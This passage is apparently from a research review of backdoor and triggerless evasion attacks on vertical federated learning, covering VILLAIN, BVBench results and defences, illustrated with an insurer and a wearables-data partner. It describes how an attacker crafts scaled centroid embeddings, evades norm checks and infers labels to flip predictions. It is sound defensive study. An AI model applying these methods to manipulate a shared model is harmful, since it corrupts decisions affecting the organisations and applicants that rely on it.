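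Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the attack can keep training from converging. The proof assumes a limit on how much the attackers disturb the gradients, and the evidence that this disturbance grows with the number of links is experimental. The bound concerns the training loss, so it does not directly show whether triggered records receive the target label.

### An attack that begins at prediction time

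*Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does not interfere with training. Until training ends, the attacker follows the protocol and only saves the embeddings that its bottom model produces. It also has one labelled record of each class.

Embeddings from a well-trained bottom model tend to form clusters by class. The attacker sorts its recorded embeddings into clusters, uses the labelled records to match clusters to classes, and computes the centre $\bar e_t$ of the target cluster. When the insurer asks about an applicant whose prediction the attacker wants to change, it sends this instead of the applicant's embedding:

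$$\tilde e = \eta\,\bar e_t + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)$$

The random noise $\varepsilon$ makes each upload slightly different, so the server can't simply search for repeated vectors. The factor $\eta$ compensates for the other parties' evidence. Suppose each of four parties contributes one point to a class, and the top model picks the class with the most points. If one party switches to the target class, the true class still wins by three points to one. Scaling that party's point by $\eta = 3$ produces a tie, and a slightly larger factor makes the target win. This illustration is not the paper's derivation, but it agrees with Liu and colleagues' advice to set $\eta$ a little above the number of benign parties per attacker. It doesn't predict their finding that success usually falls sharply when $\eta$ is more than twice that number. They suggest that extreme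 embeddings can produce other wrong labels and are easier to detect.

With four feature parties, the model assigned the target label to 94.0% of the replaced embeddings on MNIST, 86.1% on Fashion-MNIST, 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and 88.5% on CINIC-10. On Criteo, a set of advertising records split among three parties, the rate was 100%.

In the same four-party tests, VILLAIN's success rate was between 0% and 12%. Liu and colleagues measured 7.9% on CIFAR-10, whereas Bai and colleagues reported 98.6% on the same dataset, also with four parties. Label inference may be one reason for the gap. In Liu and colleagues' tests, all the attacks identified CIFAR-10 labels with only 20% to 21% success, so the other attacks may not have used their own inference methods. But poor label inference can't be the whole explanation, because VILLAIN still succeeded 99.4% of the time in a two-party version of the test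 with an equally low inference rate. The two studies also used different bottom networks. Until the gap is explained, the comparison is weak evidence that the triggerless attack is better than a well-implemented VILLAIN.

Poor label inference also limits the triggerless attack if the attacker wants to change predictions for only one class. On CIFAR-10, the attack would often replace the wrong records. The published success rate for this version counts only replaced records that belonged to the chosen class, so it excludes these mistakes. The wearables firm may not have this problem, because it can pick out an applicant by ID and only needs a suitable embedding for "low risk".

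This attack poisons no training data, so defences that look for poisoned data can't detect it. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a check at prediction time. The server stores the longest embedding each party sent late in training and replaces any longer one. This cut the attack's success rate to 0.1% on MNIST and 6.6% on Fashion-MNIST, but only to 36.5% on CIFAR-10 and 62.8% on CINIC-10, where normal embeddings vary more in length. An attacker who knows about the check could use records of its own embeddings to shorten its vector to just under the limit. That would reduce $\eta$, and the published tests don't measure how often the attack would still succeed.

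### Is it a backdoor if nobody planted anything?

Liu and colleagues argue that researchers carried the idea of a trigger over from weight sharing, where it is necessary, to vertical federated learning, where it isn't. When clients share weights, each keeps a copy of the finished model. The attacker isn't involved when a victim uses that copy, so it has to leave something in the model that will respond later. In vertical federated learning, the attacker takes part in every prediction and can change its embedding at that moment. The outcome fits their paper's definition of a targeted backdoor attack, in which honest embeddings lead to correct labels and manipulated ones lead to the attacker's label.

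The triggerless attack has the effect of a backdoor, but arguably isn't one. Zhao and colleagues define a backdoor attack as one in which an adversary manipulates training to implant a hidden association between a trigger and a prediction. In the triggerless attack, the top model is the same one that honest training would have produced, and it responds to the replaced embedding as it would to any strong sign of the target class. By the usual distinction between backdoor and evasion attacks, this is an evasion attack.

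The objection seems right, and it affects how an insurer can defend itself. An insurer that discovers VILLAIN can in principle remove the backdoor by retraining the top model on clean embeddings. Retraining doesn't stop the triggerless attack, because the top model needs to respond to genuine low-risk embeddings. The insurer has to check the embeddings it receives at prediction time or depend less on any one party. In tests by Liu and colleagues, pruning suspicious neurons from the top model left the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged, at 84.5%.

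The triggerless attack is also a baseline for planted backdoors, because it shows how much an attacker can achieve against a model that has not been poisoned. VILLAIN's pattern seems to need the poisoning, since it had little effect when the attacker chose the wrong training records to poison. The pattern also changes each embedding much less than replacing the whole vector and multiplying it by three does.

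### More parties, less control

The more parties there are, the less evidence the attacker controls. Both VILLAIN and the triggerless attack become weaker as a result, though at different speeds. The table shows success rates in percent with one attacker:

| Feature parties | VILLAIN, MNIST | VILLAIN, CIFAR-10 | VILLAIN, CINIC-10 | Triggerless, CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 94.3 |
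| 4 | 100 | 98.6 | 85.0 | 91.9 |
| 8 | 94.9 | 65.6 | 59.1 | 77.9 |
| 16 | 87.2 | 23.6 | 37.3 | 75.1 |
| 32 | – | – | – | 54.3 |

For four parties on CINIC-10, Liu and colleagues report 91.9% in this test and 88.5% in their main results. The results for the two attacks come from separate experiments with different networks, so the trend in each column is more reliable than the differences between columns. When a single party supplies all the features, the triggerless attack succeeds every time, as expected, since the attacker's embedding is then the top model's entire input.

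VILLAIN becomes less effective as the number of parties rises, because its pattern occupies a smaller part of the joined embedding and it finds target records less reliably. On CIFAR-10, the share of correctly selected records fell from 96.1% with two parties to 65.4% with 16. This drop is expected from the swapping method, because if the attacker's embedding hardly affects the prediction, replacing it with one from another class hardly raises the loss, and records of other classes can pass the test. The triggerless attacker can partly make up for its smaller share by raising $\eta$, which may be why its success falls more slowly, but a larger $\eta$ also makes the replaced embedding easier to detect.

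The number of features is only a rough measure of control. A wearables firm might hold hundreds of step counts that barely help predict risk, while a few diagnoses from the clinic are enough to predict most cases. The top model would then depend mainly on the clinic's data, and the firm's block $W_a$ would have little effect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their attack would work less well if the attacker held the least useful features. Their image experiments don't test this case, because they divide the columns of the data at random, which tends to give every party similarly useful information.

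The triggerless attack succeeded more often when the attacker trained faster than the other parties. With all learning rates at 0.01, it succeeded 50.6% of the time on CIFAR-10. When the attacker raised its own rate to 1, success rose to 98.0%. When the benign parties trained at a rate of 1 and the attacker at 0.01, success was only 2.5%. The top model probably learns to put less weight on the other parties when one party's embeddings become informative early. Adding a layer to only the attacker's bottom model had a similar effect, raising success on CIFAR-10 from 85.1% to 99.7%.

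An attacker who does this no longer follows the training protocol, so the attack loses the advantage of leaving training untouched. But the server would have difficulty catching the attacker. Bai and colleagues point out that even if the server assigns each party a learning rate, it can't easily check which rate the party used.

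## Re-testing embedding attacks under realistic conditions

Each of the embedding attacks described so far requires the attacker to know the label of at least one record. Zhao and colleagues, at the University of Hong Kong, argue that a real feature party would not know any labels. In August 2026 they published BVBench, a benchmark that runs nine published attacks and eight defences in the same system, mostly on data that separate organisations could plausibly hold. Many of the attacks did much worse than in their original papers, but a few still worked well.

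### What the attacker is supposed to know

The insurer in the earlier example does not have to tell the wearables firm what it is predicting, how many classes there are, or which class a customer belongs to. Yet every attack that Zhao and colleagues reviewed needs some of this information. VILLAIN and the attack in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) each need one example of the target class. Other attacks need several examples, or examples of every class. Two of the three versions of the HijackVFL attack need the top model's output probabilities, which normally stay with the insurer.

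Zhao and colleagues propose a threat model they call practical, in which the attacker can send any embeddings and use the returned gradients in any way, but knows nothing about the task. They conclude that none of the existing attacks is feasible under these rules. This follows from the definition, which rules out any attack that starts from a labelled record. They also report that success rates fell significantly when they removed the attacker's assumed knowledge.

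### Attacking without labels

An attacker without labels would have to sort the training records into groups that seem to share a class, plant a separate trigger for each group, and find out after deployment what each trigger does. Zhao and colleagues outline this attack and describe several obstacles to it, but don't build it.

The attacker can use gradients to separate the classes early in training but not later, probably because gradients shrink once the top model predicts most records correctly. Embeddings separate the classes only after the bottom model has learned useful features. The pace of training depends on the task, so the attacker can't easily tell which to rely on at a given point.

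An earlier paper, *Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (2022), reports close to 100% accuracy in inferring labels from gradients at various stages of training. But its method sorts the records into as many groups as there are classes, and under the practical threat model the attacker doesn't know that number. The two results also come from different systems, and gradients may reveal labels more reliably in some systems than in others.

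Triggers for different groups can also interfere with each other. When Zhao and colleagues planted several at once, some combinations reduced success slightly and others drastically. VILLAIN, LFBA and the attack by Xuan and colleagues use the same pattern in the same position for every target, so they would need changes to handle several targets. The more associations the top model has to learn, the stronger each trigger must be, which makes the triggers easier to detect.

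These obstacles matter much less if the attacker, here the wearables firm, can get the label of one low-risk customer, because it then needs only one trigger and avoids the interference.

### Nine attacks in one system

Earlier papers each used their own networks and training settings, and most tested their attacks on images cut into pieces. BVBench uses the same optimiser, learning rate and number of epochs throughout, and similar networks for similar data. In each attack, the attacker still has the prior knowledge assumed in the original paper. Where a paper gives different settings for different datasets, Zhao and colleagues carry over its CIFAR-10 settings.

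CIFAR-10 is the reference, and the other five datasets have more natural divisions between parties. Satellite, Vehicle and NUSWIDE come from Wu, Hou and He's benchmark *VERTIBENCH*, which criticises tests that split a single dataset arbitrarily. KUHAR and PTB-XL come from *MARS-VFL*, which collects data from practical applications.

Accuracy in BVBench is the average F1 score over the classes. A class's F1 score combines the share of its records that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions for that class that are right. Averaging over classes stops a common class from dominating the result.

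Attack success also averages over classes. If there are $C$ classes and $s_{c\to t}$ is the share of triggered records of class $c$ that receive the target label $t$, then

$$\text{ASR}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} s_{c\to t}$$

The sum includes records that already belong to the target class, unlike the convention used for FedProto. A trigger with no effect therefore doesn't score zero. Each record receives exactly one label, so if a model ignores the trigger, the success rates for all possible targets add up to 100% and average $1/C$. (This baseline is a calculation, not a figure from the study, and it treats the models trained for different targets as equivalent.) The table compares it with the published success rates, in percent, averaged over targets:

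| | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUSWIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature parties | 2 | 16 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Classes | 10 | 4 | 18 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Trigger with no effect | 10.0 | 25.0 | 5.6 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| BackSplitVFL | 88.0 | 100 | 72.1 | 98.8 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
| LMP | 92.0 | 69.4 | 36.4 | 58.3 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| BadVFL (Xuan) | 57.2 | 26.2 | 6.8 | 73.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 |
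| PMP | 49.6 | 29.8 | 42.5 | 32.9 | 90.6 | 94.3 |
| LFBA | 26.3 | 21.1 | 7.9 | 78.4 | 95.1 | 98.4 |
| HijackVFL | 64.1 | 38.9 | 7.8 | 28.8 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
| BAEVFL | 68.1 | 27.5 | 5.6 | 27.9 | 33.3 | 70.0 |
| VILLAIN | 10.0 | 15.1 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 40.9 | 55.3 |
| BadVFL (Naseri) | 15.5 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 20.4 | 36.6 | 49.9 |

Two unrelated attacks share the name BadVFL, so the table adds the first author of each. Xuan and colleagues originally reported a success rate above 93% with 1% of the data poisoned. In BVBench, their attack exceeds that rate on NUSWIDE and roughly matches it on Vehicle, but barely outperforms an ineffective trigger on Satellite and KUHAR.

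Zhao and colleagues write that attacks with near-perfect published results can reach only a meaningless level on realistic data, and that none does well consistently. This is accurate for several attacks but understates BackSplitVFL, which succeeds at least 72% of the time on every dataset. Five other attacks reach about 90% or more on both Vehicle and NUSWIDE. Vehicle has three classes and NUSWIDE has two, so both are closer to an insurer's decision to accept or decline an applicant than KUHAR, which has 18.

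Some attacks also reduce the model's accuracy. VILLAIN lowers accuracy on KUHAR from 62.9% to 12.4%, a drop the insurer would notice. BackSplitVFL lowers accuracy by 9.5 points on Satellite but by less than 4 on each of the other datasets.

The target class also matters. On Satellite, almost every attack worked best when it targeted the most common class. When BackSplitVFL targeted all four classes at once, it succeeded every time for the most common one and failed completely for the others. The model may have given its most common label to any embedding with a strong trigger, in which case the attack disrupted the model rather than creating four separate backdoors.

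The "realistic" datasets still leave out some difficulties of real collaborations. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of databases built from Wikidata that could in principle be used together. Only 0.2% of the pairs had records that matched completely, and in about two thirds, one database had more than twice as many columns as the other. This imbalance matters for attacks because an attacker may supply much more or much less of the information the top model uses than it would under an even split, although small public databases are a poor substitute for those of a bank and an insurer with the same customers.

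### Why VILLAIN scores both 99% and 10%

Bai and colleagues reported 98.7% success for VILLAIN on CIFAR-10 with two parties, but BVBench measured 10.0%, the score of a trigger with no effect. The network and the number of parties are unlikely to explain the gap, because Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning*, also ran VILLAIN with two parties and ResNet-18, as BVBench does, and measured 99.8%.

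Chen and colleagues tuned the attack to perform as well as possible and set the poisoning rate to 5%, five times VILLAIN's default. BVBench also uses a different optimiser from VILLAIN's original experiments. VILLAIN infers labels by comparing the sizes of gradients with fixed thresholds, so an optimiser that changes how quickly the gradients shrink could disrupt this inference. That explanation is a guess, and nobody has published a test that changes one setting at a time.

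If tuning explains the difference, both results can be right. A researcher can repeat the attack until it works, but an attacker may get only one training run and can't see the success rate during it. BVBench's figures are therefore a reasonable guide to what happens when an attacker uses published settings in an unfamiliar system. A skilled attacker might do better than those figures, especially after rehearsing on similar public data.

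Even in a fixed system, an attack's measured success can depend on when training stops. On Vehicle, BAEVFL's success rate fell from 100% to 0% within two consecutive epochs and returned to 100% two epochs later. Its average of 33.3% on that dataset could therefore mean that the attack succeeded completely for one target and failed completely for the other two.

### How accurate the labels have to be

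Zhao and colleagues varied the quality of the attacker's labels in LFBA to measure how much it matters. Where the attack worked, as on Vehicle, lowering label quality by 20% could cut success by more than 25%. On Satellite, the attack failed even with perfect labels. They conclude that label quality is decisive where an attack works, but that good labels don't guarantee success.

Lee and colleagues came to a milder conclusion about their cooperative attack, which still worked on CIFAR-10 and SVHN when label inference was not very accurate. They suggest that some errors are acceptable as long as target-class records clearly outnumber all the others the attackers select. The attackers' very strong trigger may make up for some wrongly chosen records.

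LFBA succeeded 78.4% of the time on PTB-XL, even though Zhao and colleagues report that its label inference fails there. Their measure of inference quality gives every class equal weight, whereas an attacker with one target mainly needs the records it poisons to come from that class. The inferred labels could therefore be good enough for some targets even when the overall score is poor. The benchmark could check this by reporting what share of the poisoned records belonged to the target class.

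### Strong triggers stand out

An insurer sees every embedding it receives, so it can look for unusual ones. Zhao and colleagues take the largest entry of an embedding, ignoring its sign, and compare it with those of the same party's training embeddings. If $F$ is the share of training embeddings with a smaller largest entry, the embedding's stealthiness score is

$$S = \min\big(1,\; 2(1-F)\big)$$

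An embedding whose largest entry exceeds 99% of those seen in training scores 0.02. An entirely typical one scores 1.

This score's ability to separate poisoned embeddings from clean ones was measured as the probability that it rates a randomly chosen poisoned embedding as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. The probability was close to 1 for successful attacks and about 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks that succeeded less than 20% of the time. The check worked almost as well when the insurer did not know the records' labels, as would be the case for a new applicant.

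This weakens the case for BackSplitVFL as a practical threat. Its triggers are no larger than the largest values in clean embeddings, but such values are rare, so the insurer can catch the triggers with a cut-off at the 99th percentile. An attacker that expected this check could use a weaker trigger, since it can compute the same percentiles from its own embeddings. BVBench doesn't measure how much that would reduce the attack's success. Its nine attacks also don't include the one Li, Ma and colleagues designed specifically for stealth in *Silent Poisoning*.

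### Removing a backdoor without removing the party

If the insurer came to suspect the wearables firm, it would have to train a new system to leave the firm out, because every prediction needs the firm's embedding. It would also lose the activity data. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider limiting a backdoor's effect more useful than only detecting it.

The defence by Chen and colleagues tries to do this by changing only the top model. After training, the insurer takes the records of one class that the model also predicts correctly. It sorts their joined embeddings into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspect. The difference between the suspect records and known clean records of the class gives an estimate of the trigger:

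$$\hat\delta_m = \text{mean}\big(H_{\text{suspect}}^{(m)}\big) - \text{mean}\big(H_{\text{clean}}^{(m)}\big)$$

where $H$ stands for the joined embeddings and $m$ for the class. The insurer adds $\hat\delta_m$ to clean records of other classes and counts how many the model now assigns to class $m$. It repeats this for every class, and the class with the highest count is the likely target. Finally, it fine-tunes the top model so that records with the estimated trigger get their true labels again and clean records keep theirs.

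Chen and colleagues tested the defence with two parties and set aside 5% of the training data as clean records. They ran two attacks, VILLAIN and one that swaps embeddings and gradients between records. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced VILLAIN's success from 99.8% to 1.4%, and accuracy stayed at 82.5%. Across both attacks and all four datasets, average success with the defence was at most 10.8%, and accuracy fell by at most 3.5 points.

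The defence may not depend on its trigger estimate. On CINIC-10 the defence was barely better than chance at identifying VILLAIN's poisoned records, but the attack's success rate still fell from 99.9% to 5.7%. Fine-tuning on clean data with almost any perturbation might have a similar effect. Repeating the fine-tuning with a random vector in place of $\hat\delta_m$ would show how much the estimate contributes.

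The method also assumes that poisoned records are the minority in their class. With ten equally common classes, an attacker could break this assumption by poisoning slightly more than 5% of all records, all in the target class. The smaller cluster would then contain the clean records, and the estimated trigger would be close to zero. This is reasoning from the method, not a published result. The insurer also needs clean embeddings from every party for comparison, including the party it suspects. Zhao and colleagues object that it can't count on having them, and they make the same objection to the other three defences designed for vertical federated learning.

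### Defences in BVBench

The next table gives the results for those four defences, averaged over all nine attacks and all targets. Each cell gives attack success, then accuracy on clean records, both in percent.

| | No defence | Label consistency | GBD | VFLMonitor | VFLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 37.3 / 63.7 | 36.3 / 66.1 | 21.2 / 60.9 | 30.7 / 56.2 | 30.6 / 18.7 |
| KUHAR | 20.5 / 62.8 | 21.5 / 50.6 | 15.2 / 60.0 | 7.1 / 26.2 | 6.2 / 0.3 |
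| PTB-XL | 49.5 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 39.5 | 30.1 / 40.5 | 25.5 / 25.4 | 24.4 / 5.1 |
| Vehicle | 73.7 / 83.7 | 72.1 / 83.1 | 37.6 / 81.1 | 29.0 / 62.5 | 33.6 / 22.4 |
| NUSWIDE | 82.8 / 78.1 | 72.5 / 76.9 | 71.8 / 74.0 | 60.1 / 76.7 | 50.0 / 41.9 |

The label-consistency defence has almost no effect except on NUSWIDE. Chen and colleagues chose its learning rate separately for each dataset, whereas BVBench reuses one set of settings, so tuning may explain part of the gap between their results here too. BVBench also includes attacks that they did not test. But an insurer has no known backdoor to tune a defence on, so poor results with fixed settings are a serious weakness.

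VFLIP lowers attack success mainly by ruining the model. On NUSWIDE, attack success under VFLIP is exactly 50% and accuracy is the same on clean and triggered records, as one would expect if the model gave every record the same label. GBD, which detects backdoors at prediction time, best balances protection and accuracy. On Vehicle, it lowers attack success to near the 33.3% expected from an ineffective trigger, and accuracy falls by only 2.6 points. Simple defences sometimes do better than specialised ones. Adding noise to the gradients or normalising the embeddings cuts attack success on NUSWIDE to about 54% and lowers accuracy by about two points or less, but neither comes close to stopping the attacks on Vehicle.

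A defence can also block the attacker's label and still leave the insurer giving the applicant another wrong one, so Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on triggered records after each defence. For GBD on Vehicle, it was 32.1%, slightly lower than with no defence. VFLMonitor did much better on NUSWIDE, with 73.2% accuracy on triggered records and 76.7% on clean ones. With only two classes, though, a record that doesn't receive the attacker's label must receive the other one.

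### Could the attacker learn the task anyway?

Whether the practical threat model is realistic depends on what parties tell each other before training. Liu and colleagues, unlike Zhao and colleagues, consider it realistic to assume that the attacker has a small amount of labelled data. They argue that parties agree on the training objective and usually share a few examples beforehand. The attacker might also buy labelled data or find it in public sources.

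The insurance example rather supports Liu and colleagues. The wearables firm has negotiated a contract with an insurer, so it can probably guess that the predictions concern risk. An employee who wears one of the firm's devices and has a cheap policy may provide the one low-risk example that VILLAIN needs. The firm wouldn't have to find that person in the training data, because it could compute the embedding from the employee's own activity records. (These are plausible routes, not documented cases.)

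Predictions can also leak labels. Bai and colleagues note that a server may return predicted labels to users after training. If the insurer retrains its model every year, the wearables firm could use last year's decisions as labels for this year's attack. Zhao and colleagues, in outlining an attack without labels, also assume that the attacker can observe how the deployed system responds to its triggers. An attacker that never learns the outcomes could not find out which trigger leads to a low-risk prediction.

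A firm can know a project's purpose without knowing its labels. The insurer might use two risk classes or ten, and a cheap policy might reflect a discount rather than low risk. The firm's guesses could be wrong often enough to spoil an attack that depends on accurate labels. Evidence from real contracts would help settle how much feature parties usually know, but it is scarce, and Wu, Qin and colleagues note that organisations have put very few vertical systems into practical use. Until more evidence is available, an insurer would be wise to assume that a feature party can obtain at least one label.
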